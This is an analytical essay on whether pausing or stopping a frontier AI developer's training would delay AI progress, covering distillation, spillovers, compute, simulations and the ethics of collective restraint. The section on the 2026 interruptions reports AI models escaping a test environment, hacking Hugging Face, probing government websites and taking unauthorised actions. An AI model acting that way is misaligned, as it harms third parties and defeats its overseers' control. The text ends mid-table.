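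The history of that gap is hard to interpret. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the American think tank SCSP, shows it shrinking from about 26 points on Epoch AI's index in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widening to 9 by November 2025. The gap narrowed most before the campaigns that Anthropic counted, although earlier copying may have gone unnoticed. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers made real advances of their own, and that these can't be separated from the gains from distillation using benchmark scores.

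### One developer stops, or all of them do

If Anthropic alone stopped training, Chinese developers would lose much less than these estimates suggest. They could keep learning from the Claude models already on sale, then from OpenAI's once those were better. Anthropic says Zhipu has already made a similar switch, turning to an older Claude model and another American company's best model when it failed to get what it wanted on hacking from Claude Fable. At most, distillers would lose the difference between the best model to learn from and the next best, and only while that difference lasted.

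Rivals can also distill from open-weight models. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, expects developers to do this more, because the best open-weight models are now strong and easy to modify. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers have in turn built products on Chinese open models.

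Withholding a finished model prevents distillation more effectively than stopping training does. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which it offers to the general public.

Lifland and colleagues say that slowing American companies would also slow China. They have in mind a slowdown by all American companies, which would leave Chinese developers with no equally good teacher model to switch to. Their reasoning seems sound for the date of the first strong open-weight model, since Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models. It applies much less to Google or OpenAI if Anthropic stops, because both already have strong models of their own and these disclosures contain no accusation that either company trained on Claude's outputs.

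*Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* is less pessimistic, predicting that even a complete loss of distillation would be a temporary setback. It expects independent developers to suffer most, because large technology companies have plenty of data from their own products and Chinese suppliers could produce more of it. The tighter restrictions of late 2026 may eventually test this prediction. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that the gap could reach nine months. But the crackdown on distillation coincided with new limits on chips, so a wider gap wouldn't show which had caused it.

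### Leaks, departing staff and competitive pressure

A rival can gain more from theft than from distillation, because it may get the model's parameters or the code used for training. The parameters of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. A year later, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files on the company's AI chips and data centres. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead illusory if other countries can take most of it overnight by copying models or secrets. A developer that stopped training would still have secrets worth stealing but would produce few new ones.

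Staff legally carry knowledge between companies when they change jobs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, where several had worked on GPT-3, and they had their own chatbot within about two years. Epoch AI notes that researchers move in both directions between richer and poorer companies. But the richest developers pay best. Early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs.

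Competitors also push each other to move faster. In early December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's models on many tests, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT. This pressure may well have brought forward the release of GPT-5.2 later that month, though not the training behind it.

A participant in a 2023 forum discussion guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought later AI systems forward by three to five months. He reasoned that OpenAI had no other close competitor at the time, so without Anthropic it would have released ChatGPT and GPT-4 later and felt less need to add features. He expected the effect to grow because earlier products attracted money and talent sooner. The person he was debating doubted this, replying that releasing a product a few months early doesn't bring every later advance forward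 by the same amount. He argued that research would have continued in the meantime, that the main companies already had enough money to work at nearly full speed, and that GPT-4 would have impressed investors just as much if it had come out later.

The reply is more convincing about when a model first exists, while the original argument is stronger about when customers can buy it. Either way, the situation has changed since 2023, when OpenAI had one close competitor. By late 2026 several American companies were within months of each other, so removing one would leave the others with almost as much reason to hurry.

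### How much depends on a few companies

Some people think the leading companies matter far more than the short gaps suggest. The commenter who cited o1 thought it plausible that stopping Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together would delay human-level AI by 5 to 10 years. He thought nobody else was pursuing that goal nearly as effectively, and that other companies were either following the three leaders or working on dead ends. In a separate discussion, another forum user guessed that if the same three companies disappeared, the field would be set back a year or two before others took their place.

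Both estimates of the delay are guesses, but recent evidence supports the shorter one. The gap between the three leaders and the next developers is now months, so most of a 5-to-10-year delay would have to come from lost spillovers. Meta already has enough computing power for frontier training and a competitive model of its own. It could hire many of the leaders' former staff and would keep its existing code models to help with the research. A delay of several years is still possible if progress soon requires another idea as important as reasoning models and nobody else is willing to risk pursuing it.

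Another forum contributor made a similar argument about OpenAI. Without it, he thought, other organisations might not have scaled up language models for many years. Many academics had doubted that making models larger would keep improving them, and unfashionable research fields can stagnate for a long time, as neural networks once did. He also expected large projects to make further scaling easier, because they teach engineers how to run big clusters of chips and encourage suppliers to build more of them.

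But other companies were already building larger language models. Google released one with 11 billion parameters in October 2019, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion in February 2020, three months before GPT-3. OpenAI's smaller GPT-2 had appeared before both, so they aren't fully independent evidence. GPT-3 was ten times the size of Microsoft's model, and its ability to learn a task from a few examples persuaded many people that scale was worth paying for. Without OpenAI, the step to GPT-3's scale might have come a year or more later, but it's hard to believe Google and Microsoft would have ignored it for a decade.

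### What rivals would gain

A cut-off would also free up computing power. Frontier developers already rent it from each other. In 2026, Anthropic agreed a deal for extra capacity with SpaceX, whose AI division competes with it. Anthropic said the capacity would arrive "in the near term" and raised Claude's usage limits at the same time. If a frontier developer stopped paying for its chips, their owners would probably find new customers quickly, including some of its rivals.

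If Anthropic stopped and Google DeepMind took over all of its computing, Google's total would rise by about 75%, based on Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025. That equals a little under three months of growth at the rates used earlier. If Google got a third of Anthropic's chips, it would gain about one month.

More computing may also speed up research. Parrack suggests that a company with 3.5 times as much computing as a competitor might do research about 1.9 times as fast. On the same curve, 75% more computing would make Google's research about a third faster, and getting a third of Anthropic's chips would make it about 12% faster. This gain would grow over time as long as Google kept the extra computing.

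These are generous assumptions. A company that stops training voluntarily may keep its chips to serve customers and study safety, in which case rivals get none of them. If its customers leave, rivals will need some of the released chips to serve them and can't use them all for research. Non-AI businesses would also bid for the chips.

Customers could move to rivals faster than chips could. Anthropic's September report mentions people who run DeepSeek's models inside Claude Code, so for some programmers, changing models means little more than changing a setting. They would leave as competitors' models became clearly better, not on the day training stopped, and would take with them the revenue and session data that help pay for and train the next model.

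OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 showed that staff can move almost at once. After the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had promised them jobs. They stayed because he returned within days. If they had left, Microsoft would have gained most of a frontier developer's expertise in a week. Employees who agreed with a voluntary pause would be less likely to leave, particularly if the company kept paying them.

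Investors are harder to predict. If they thought one company had made a mistake, they could put their money into its competitors. If it stopped because of a danger its rivals shared, investors might become more cautious about the whole industry, and the rivals might even pause too.

### Would somebody else have made the discovery?

Historians and sociologists of science have long studied whether discoveries depend on particular people. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. For example, Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both designed telephones. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that once a society has the necessary knowledge and enough able people, somebody will probably take the next step.

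Robert Merton and Elinor Barber studied 264 cases of multiple discovery, most of which involved two people. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), Merton argued that many discoveries look unique only because other researchers give up when they hear that somebody has beaten them. If so, a list of multiple discoveries understates how many discoveries would have happened without the first discoverer.

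Even if others would eventually make the same discovery, it may take them much longer. Merton reported that in about a fifth of cases of independent discovery, the discoveries came within a single year, but in about a third they were ten years or more apart. For example, Paul Werbos described how to train neural networks with backpropagation, the method every modern language model uses, in his 1974 thesis. It became widely known only after others worked it out again in the mid-1980s.

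Leading AI companies seem more likely than most scientists to duplicate each other's work quickly. They hire from the same universities, read the same papers, use similar chips and watch each other's products closely. Secrecy increases duplication, because each company has to rediscover what the others won't publish. But multiple discovery concerns ideas, and a frontier model also requires billions of dollars and a gigawatt data centre, which independent inventors of the telephone didn't need.

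Merton also explained how one person could matter a great deal even if somebody else would have made each of their discoveries. The physicist Lord Kelvin made at least 32 discoveries that others also made independently, but it took 30 other scientists to match them. A leading AI company may be similar. For each of its improvements, some rival might be only a few months behind, but no single rival is working on all of them. Without the leader, rivals would have to find the improvements separately and would be slower to combine them, especially if they kept them secret from each other.

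### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Studies of scientists who died unexpectedly come closer to testing what happens when a leader disappears. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active, comparing their co-authors with similar researchers whose eminent collaborators had survived. After the death, the co-authors' output, weighted by journal quality, fell by 5% to 8% and didn't recover. The fall was larger for co-authors who worked on similar topics to the scientist who died, but not for those who had only worked nearby.

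If a rival developer slowed down by the same proportion, two years of progress would take five to nine weeks longer. This is only an illustration. The loss of one company might slow its rivals less, because competing companies see mostly finished products, whereas co-authors work with a scientist directly. It might instead slow them more, because a single company can employ thousands of people and supply a much larger share of a field's new methods than any one biologist.

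*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, compared the research areas of 452 eminent life scientists who died early with those of similar scientists who lived. After a death, former collaborators published about a fifth less in the scientist's area. Researchers who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The total number of papers changed little.

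Newcomers who entered a field after its leading scientist died often drew on different earlier research. They seem to have avoided the field while that scientist was alive. Even after the death, fewer entered when the scientist's collaborators controlled journals or research funding. A dominant AI company could discourage newcomers in a similar way by attracting most of the customers, engineers and investment. If it stopped training, a competitor with an unusual approach might get the money to try it.

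Entering frontier AI development would be harder than entering a new area of biology. A biologist can do that with an ordinary grant, but a frontier developer needs more computing than almost anyone can afford, so the companies most likely to fill the gap left by a leading developer are its existing competitors. If the developer closes, its staff can take much of what they know to those competitors, an advantage that biologists entering a field after a leading scientist's death did not have. If it instead keeps its staff and their work to itself, its rivals lose its ideas without gaining its people, which is much closer to what happened to the dead scientists' collaborators.

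## How much delay does a pause of weeks or months cause?

Pausing one part of training for a few weeks probably sets a developer back by less than the pause itself, because the research that continues makes up some of the time. In simulations by the AI Futures Project, postponing one pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A 14-day wait before using new models for research causes a longer delay if it applies to every model, because AI now does a good deal of the work on its own successors.

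### The interruptions of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted training at least four times between July and December 2026. Each time they stopped only some of it.

| Period | Developer | What stopped | Announced length |
|---|---|---|---|
| July or August | OpenAI | reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | two weeks |
| Summer | Anthropic | training of unreleased models | several weeks |
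| From about 25 September | OpenAI | training of its most advanced models | until it had more safeguards |
| November to January | Anthropic | pretraining of its next model | at least six weeks |

OpenAI's first pause came after its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then restored these uses one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. Smaller training runs and other research and product work continued, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

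The exact dates are uncertain. OpenAI didn't reply to a question about when the slowdown began, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the halt to July, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, dates it to August. The two weeks must have fallen between the incident and 18 August.

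The new safeguards may delay OpenAI more than the pause did. The company estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing needed to run it. If that increase applied to all of its computing, which it doesn't, OpenAI would lose about seven weeks of growth in computing at the rates used earlier.

Anthropic's summer pause came after two security incidents in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. OpenAI stopped training again in September, after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, and gave no date for resuming. A few days later it also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said hadn't quite met the company's standard (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

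Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the delay that began in November was a precaution and didn't follow an incident. Anthropic mainly wanted time to better secure its models' parameters and improve its methods for making models behave as intended. One reader of StanislavKrym's article pointed out that the company was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety work, which could slow it down more than the delay.

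The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks under export controls differed from a pause in training, because both models already existed and the suspension did not necessarily stop any training.

So far, nobody has identified a measurable delay from any of these events. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still took first place on Epoch AI's index in the autumn, but that is weak evidence about the training OpenAI paused, because the company was already assessing Astra's hacking ability in early August.

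Google moved closer to the leaders over the same months, as one would expect if the pauses had slowed the leaders. It may also have improved for its own reasons. *美国巨头“摔杯为号”！同意推迟模型训练，人类应该拿回AI的控制权了* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网科技, cites a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, partly credited AI-assisted research for Gemini's faster progress. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused around the same time, so neither company's progress can be used to estimate how the other would have done without a pause.

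The November delay will be hard to judge too, because outsiders don't know when Anthropic would otherwise have finished the model. If AI research is speeding up, the delayed model could still arrive sooner than the old trend predicted.

### Does the lost time come back?

*Cruxes for overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes two simple pictures of what happens when a leading developer pauses larger training runs and later resumes them. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a six-week pause makes every later model six weeks late. In the other, progress follows an underlying curve that keeps rising during the pause, and the developer catches up with it after resuming. Overhang is the potential for catch-up that builds during the pause. In the formula given earlier, the recovered share c is 0 in the first picture and 1 in the second. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere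 in between but doesn't know where.

A pretraining run that starts six weeks late can recover time if researchers have found better methods in the meantime or the developer has received more chips. At the rates used earlier, better methods would raise the developer's effective computing by about 13% in six weeks, and methods and chips together would raise it by about 31%.

| What the delayed run uses | How far behind the trend it is |
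|---|---|
| the original methods and amount of computing | 6 weeks |
| newer methods, original amount of computing | about 3 weeks |
| newer methods and more computing | not behind |

The first row is closest to what would happen if the developer stopped everything. The last row is closer to Anthropic's position, if its research continues and its new chips arrive on schedule.

To find out which picture is closer to the truth, AI Impacts suggests asking how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had done a training run of that size in 2018. If it would have been almost as good, computing power is nearly all that matters, and a developer could recover from a pause by using more chips. But if methods improved threefold a year, a run of that size in 2018 would have been worth only about an eightieth as much as in 2022. In that case, much of the progress in those four years came from research,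 and a pause that stopped research would have lost that progress.

AI Impacts also asks whether a developer could suddenly do a run much larger than any before it without wasting most of the extra computing. It expects a run of 10^28 operations to go better if the developer did a run one-tenth that size a year earlier. If engineers have a lot to learn from each increase in size, catching up will be slow. A good historical comparison would help, but AI Impacts doubts that one exists. OpenAI's postponed reinforcement learning run might provide a small one, though only OpenAI knows what it expected from that run.

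Several feedback loops make a developer less likely to recover all the time it loses in a pause. Better models bring in revenue and investment, attract researchers and produce useful data. A developer that stopped completely for a year would lose some of each, while one that delayed a single run for six weeks would lose very little, because it could go on selling its current models. Developers can therefore probably make up a larger share of the lost time after a short, narrow pause than after a long, broad one.

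The delay also depends on how the restriction ends. A company that chooses to pause can restart at any time, and a court can suddenly overturn a government's limit. If a government instead raises the limit gradually, developers can't use up the overhang all at once.

Different restrictions leave companies with different resources to use when the restrictions end. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but warn that companies would keep discovering better methods they weren't yet allowed to use. Once the limit ended, companies might return close to the original trend. A limit on computing for research would leave them with chips they could switch back to research.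 A delay before they could use new models for research would leave more capable models ready for use.

Unused methods could also leak. If Anthropic's researchers found a better way to pretrain models in December, a rival that learned of it could use it before Anthropic did. Anthropic would then lose part of its lead because of the delay, while the world might get the next level of ability almost on time.

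### Code models that speed up AI research

A code model can help its developer build the next one. Michaël Trazzi gave an example in *Why Copilot Accelerates Timelines* (2022). If a version of Copilot correctly completes 1% of lines, programmers become about 1% more productive, including those building the next version. That version arrives slightly sooner and completes more lines. A company that keeps such a tool to itself extends its lead with each version, but if it releases the tool, or rivals soon build their own, they all speed up together.

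Readers objected that each version may be harder to build than the last, in which case a 1% gain in productivity might not bring the next version any sooner. They also objected that faster programming doesn't speed up the slower parts of research. If programming takes half of the research time and AI makes it ten times faster, research as a whole goes only 1.8 times as fast, and even instant programming would only double the speed. Trazzi accepted that the gains in 2022 were marginal.

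METR estimated that by late 2026 Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, which matches four-fifths of a doubling (2^0.8). They consider this a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, presumably because progress also depends on computing power.

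The figure is uncertain. If AI were responsible for 80% of the acceleration, it would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 to 2.4 across METR's whole range. METR's estimate also covers only one company.

The effect of the leader stopping depends greatly on whether rivals get the same help. Suppose a leader that is ahead by three months of progress at the normal pace stops for good. The table shows how much later the world would reach the level of ability that the leader would otherwise have reached a year later, ignoring spillovers and transferred resources.

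| Leader's pace before stopping | Rival's pace | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| normal | normal | 3 months |
| 1.7 times normal | 1.7 times normal | 1.8 months |
| 1.7 times normal | normal | 11.4 months |

In the second row, the rival covers the same gap more quickly, so the delay is shorter. In the third row, the leader would have made more than 20 months of normal progress in that year, and the rival needs all of that time plus the original three months to reach the same point. If only the leader benefits from AI research tools, stopping it could therefore cause a delay several times as long as its current lead.

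Large American companies are probably closer to the second row. Kavukcuoglu's remarks suggest that Google is getting similar help. Google has also been catching up, when it should have fallen further behind if the leaders had a growing private advantage. GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview on PortBench within weeks, so any advantage Anthropic gained from using Mythos Preview early had little time to grow.

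The third row may better describe a rival with far fewer chips, since running thousands of AI agents takes a lot of computing power. The row could also apply to American companies if one of them used a much better code model internally for a year while withholding it from rivals.

### What the simulations found

The AI Futures Project built a model to forecast this feedback, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Its main inputs are the computing used for training and experiments, and the work of human and AI researchers. It combines them in a loop:

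1. Researchers use computing to run experiments and find better training methods.
2. Better methods and more training computing produce a more capable AI model.
3. That model takes over more of the programming and becomes better at choosing which experiments to run, a skill the forecasters call research taste.
4. Research speeds up, and the loop begins again.

The forecasters run the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs and report the median. Their milestones include, in order, a superhuman AI researcher, AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work, and superintelligence. They define a superhuman AI researcher roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

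The forecasters estimate a delay by comparing simulated progress with and without a restriction. The first, second and fourth rows below come from Lifland, the third and fifth from Gould and Bostock, and the last from Larsen and Dean.

| Restriction | Who would follow it | Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay one pretraining run by 6 weeks | Anthropic alone | dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
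| Wait 14 days before using each new model for research | Anthropic alone | superhuman AI researcher; white-collar automation | about 2 weeks; about 4 weeks |
| The same 14-day wait | Anthropic alone | superintelligence | 37 days |
| Wait 60 to 90 days | all frontier companies, under a proposed law | superhuman AI researcher; white-collar automation | about 2 months; 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait 60 days | all frontier companies, under a proposed law | superintelligence | 126 days |
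| Limit capabilities research to 15% of computing | AI companies generally | rapid AI-driven progress | about a year |

The second column shows who has adopted each restriction or would have to follow it, but it doesn't imply that the forecasters simulated an industry in which only some companies complied. The example Lifland links to follows a lab labelled as the leader, so the delays are best read as delays to the restricted leader. Progress worldwide would be delayed as much only if rivals followed the same rule or trailed the leader by more than the length of the delay.

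This hardly matters for the six-week delay, because Anthropic would lose two or three days and rivals are usually further behind than that. It could matter a good deal for the 14-day wait. If a rival were 17 days behind, as OpenAI was when it released GPT-5.2 after Claude Opus 4.5, the world would lose at most 17 of the 37 days, apart from any spillovers.

A simplified calculation shows how a 14-day wait that recurs with each new model can add up to a 37-day delay. It is an illustration and much cruder than the AI Futures Project's model. Let the speed of research be proportional to the ability of the best model that researchers are allowed to use, and let them wait w days before using each improvement. For short waits, research then becomes M times as fast as it is today about

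delay = w × ln(M)

days later than it would have without the wait. Each doubling of research speed adds about 0.7w to the delay, because researchers are always working with a model that is w days out of date. A 14-day wait adds nearly ten days per doubling, so a delay of 37 days corresponds to just under four doublings.

This also helps explain why Lifland found a longer delay for white-collar automation than for the earlier milestone. More rounds of improvement come before white-collar automation, and each adds to the delay. The formula overstates the effect of longer waits, because waiting slows the same growth that makes each day of waiting cause so much delay. Gould and Bostock's results show a similar pattern, with each day of a 14-day wait delaying superintelligence by 2.6 days, compared with 2.1 days for each day of a 60-day wait.

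Lifland's figures for the 60-to-90-day wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. Anthropic's pledge, as quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), covers only models that advance "the frontier of capabilities". If Anthropic counted only major new models as advancing the frontier, it could use many smaller improvements immediately and would lose less time.

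A stricter rule would cover every saved version of a model during training. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that a developer register each version with an auditor, then use it only for safety testing during a waiting period that might start at 10 days and rise to 90. The developer could keep training that version during the wait.

Häggström considers 14 days absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that Anthropic needs six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a critical level. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, more than twice the delay that Gould and Bostock found, but this total counts each wait as a complete halt. Even so, Gould and Bostock conclude that a 60-day wait falls far short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing would provide.

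All these results also depend on how strongly AI speeds up research, and the forecasters have changed their views on this. In December 2025, their new model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous one had. In November 2026, after METR's report, all of them expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. METR's estimate had surprised them, because less than three months earlier even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November.

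Lifland and colleagues then looked only at simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those simulations was February 2027. The median was later when they also required AI's speed-up of progress in May to be only 1.2-fold. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

The estimated delays may be more reliable than the dates. In the simplified formula above, the delay depends on how much research speeds up before a milestone, not on how soon that happens. But if AI no longer speeds up research much, because experiments or chips become the limit, waiting to use new models will slow a developer's progress very little.

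### Why delaying pretraining does so little

Six weeks of lost pretraining causes a delay of only two or three days, partly because a developer can improve its models in other ways, such as applying more reinforcement learning to a model it has already pretrained. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may be good enough for this later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, reaching the milestone in the simulation might not require the postponed model.

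Continued research also improves the postponed run, because Anthropic can spend the six weeks testing methods on small models and preparing data, then use the results in January. annawang prefers a wait on internal use to a ban on further training partly because unused methods accumulate when training stops. Unlike the 14-day wait, the delay happens only once.

Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay. The true figure would also be higher if the next big gain in coding ability required a better pretrained model. The simulation is more informative about AI research as a whole than about customers waiting for the next Claude, who might well get it six weeks late.

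A limit on research computing works differently because it affects everything the company does to improve its models. Larsen and Dean would count training runs, experiments, data preparation and the use of AI agents for these tasks toward the limit. A 15% limit would cut this computing by a factor of 4.3 from the 64% in their illustrative breakdown. At the rates used earlier, that would return a company to the research computing it had about 14 months earlier. This is close to their estimate of a year's delay, although the simple comparison leaves out the feedback from AI to research.

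They describe the year as a rough estimate. It assumes that the limit starts in January 2027, that companies don't hide research from the auditors, and that the limit lasts. A company that ended the limit could immediately move its chips back to research and recover some of the lost time.

If only one company accepted the 15% limit, it might still fall a year behind its old schedule, but overall progress would be delayed by much less than a year if a rival was only a few months behind that company.

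## If others would build it anyway, is there still a reason to stop?

A developer can have a reason to stop even if it is right that its rivals would carry on. The rivals may be carrying on only because they expect the developer to do the same, in which case a joint stop could work even though everyone's forecast is correct. Stopping alone gains little time, so the case for it rests mostly on the chance that others will follow. Events in 2026 offer only weak evidence that they would.

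### What the forecast leaves out

Predicting that others would build it anyway is not enough to conclude that stopping is pointless. Years of competition between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show that each company builds when it expects the others to build. Nobody knows how the others would respond if one of the leaders stopped, because no frontier developer has stopped for long enough to find out.

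Even if rivals would certainly continue, a short delay might be worthwhile. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that he saw little sense in the pause people proposed in 2023, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He now thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, because current models show many of the problems researchers need to study. On this view, the value of a delay depends on how people use it as well as on its length.

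### Acts that matter only together

The philosopher Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) separately examines several arguments about how little a single act matters, including "if I don't do it, someone else will." Glover wrote that most of us don't take this excuse very seriously, but that it is hard to refute if only consequences count.

Some of these arguments rest on what *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), Pomona College's lecture notes on the paper, calls size illusions. A contribution can look trivial beside an enormous problem and still matter a good deal to the people it affects. Two weeks may be long enough to fix a serious security flaw, even though it seems like nothing next to a decade of AI progress.

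In Glover's best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each with a plate of a hundred baked beans. If each bandit steals one person's lunch, each has plainly harmed somebody. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, the villagers go just as hungry, though none of them could notice the loss of any single bean. By Glover's Principle of Divisibility, each bandit has still caused a hundredth of the harm.

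The principle applies to harms that build up gradually, but not where there is an absolute threshold. In an election, for example, one vote changes the result only if the count is close enough. Stopping one of several equally advanced developers is more like withholding a vote, because the next level of ability arrives on the same date as long as one of them continues. Spillovers are more like the gradual harms, because each paper, product or departing engineer may bring a rival's next model forward by an amount too small to measure.

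Glover also thought that one person's refusal makes it easier for others to refuse, because acts of moral independence help to weaken social pressure. So an act with no direct effect can still matter for the example it sets.

He was less worried about fairness. He distinguished between a person who stops helping to push a car, so that the others have to push harder, and a person who doesn't vote, which doesn't burden other voters. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) points out that someone who cares about fairness for its own sake would object that both have failed to do their part. By that standard, a company that broke a joint pause would wrong the others even if its cheating didn't lead to any model being built sooner.

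In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued that an act can be wrong even if it harms nobody by itself, because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. To identify who is responsible, he looked for the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

Suppose developer A would reach a dangerous level of ability in January, B in February, C in March and D in December. A, B and C each consider stopping permanently. The table ignores spillovers and transferred resources.

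| Who stops | The level arrives in | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | January | none |
| A | February | 1 month |
| B, C or both | January | none |
| A and C | February | 1 month |
| A and B | March | 2 months |
| A, B and C | December | 11 months |

A, B and C each correctly predict that the other two will continue. A calculates that stopping alone would delay the level by one month, while B and C calculate that it would cause no delay. Their separate effects add up to one month, but stopping together would delay the level by eleven. On Parfit's test, all three are responsible for the level arriving in January instead of December. If the harm is that such a model exists at all, the responsible group also has to include D.

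Parfit's principle explains what is wrong with the three companies' behaviour as a group, but it still doesn't settle what A should do if B and C really won't stop. A can gain only a month by stopping alone.

Parfit also thought it mattered whether somebody else would take your place. In one of his examples, you and three other people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform to raise a lift. But a fifth person is ready to replace you, and you could save ten other people on your own. Parfit thought you should save the ten. Similarly, if rivals would take a developer's place anyway, its staff might do more good by working on safety. That would be a reason to stop even if stopping delayed no one.

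### How a forecast can make itself true

If companies A, B and C each continue training because they expect the others to, their predictions come true partly because they all believed them. The accuracy of those predictions therefore doesn't show that the companies couldn't have stopped together.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) noticed a similar danger in their own work. To study a bad case, they assumed that AI companies care only about profit, although they didn't believe this. They warned that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. An employee who hears that every company will always race may stop arguing for anything else.

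Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, argued that technology is much less inevitable than people in these debates assume. She listed technologies that she thought were valuable but that people had pursued far more slowly than they could have, because of worries about safety or ethics:

- Cloning people and altering their genes. Countries with very different cultures have barely pursued either, without an explicit agreement between them, although Grace thinks it would make them more competitive. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.
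- Early research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The researchers organised a moratorium themselves, then agreed guidelines that ruled out certain experiments.
- Vaccines against strep A. US regulators banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.
- Nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food and geoengineering.

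Even without such worries, useful inventions can go undeveloped for a long time. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930.

These examples refute the claim that somebody always builds a profitable technology as soon as it becomes possible, but they are weaker evidence about code models. A regulator's ban on vaccine trials shows that governments can stop research, but it doesn't show that competitors will restrain themselves. Nobody had built a large business on human cloning before countries rejected it, whereas AI companies already earn billions from code models and have spent heavily on the next ones. The genetics cases are the closest comparison, because restraint spread between countries that could have gained by going ahead.

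Grace also thinks that people picture coordination too narrowly, as a global treaty that everybody is tempted to break. Developers could avoid a kind of model without a treaty if they came to believe that it would probably ruin them, or if building it became shameful. Similarly, almost nobody eats sand because almost nobody wants to, and hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street because it would seem odd, even though some people prefer how they look. Grace also suspects that people treat a temporary delay as if it were no delay at all.

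### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but if both refuse, they end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Axios used the term in July 2026 to describe AI companies' position. AI might be safer if everyone slowed down together, but a company or country that slowed down alone would risk falling behind. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had just signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition calling for an international way to slow AI development.

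Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous the players think the technology is. Grace illustrated this with a game in which two players each have ten units of wealth and building costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes the other's ten. If building causes a catastrophe, both lose everything. The table shows one player's average result.

| Chance that building causes a catastrophe | Your choice | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
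|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | hold back | 0 | −10 |
| 0% | build | +9 | −1 |
| 50% | hold back | 0 | −10 |
| 50% | build | −1 | −6 |
| 100% | hold back | 0 | −10 |
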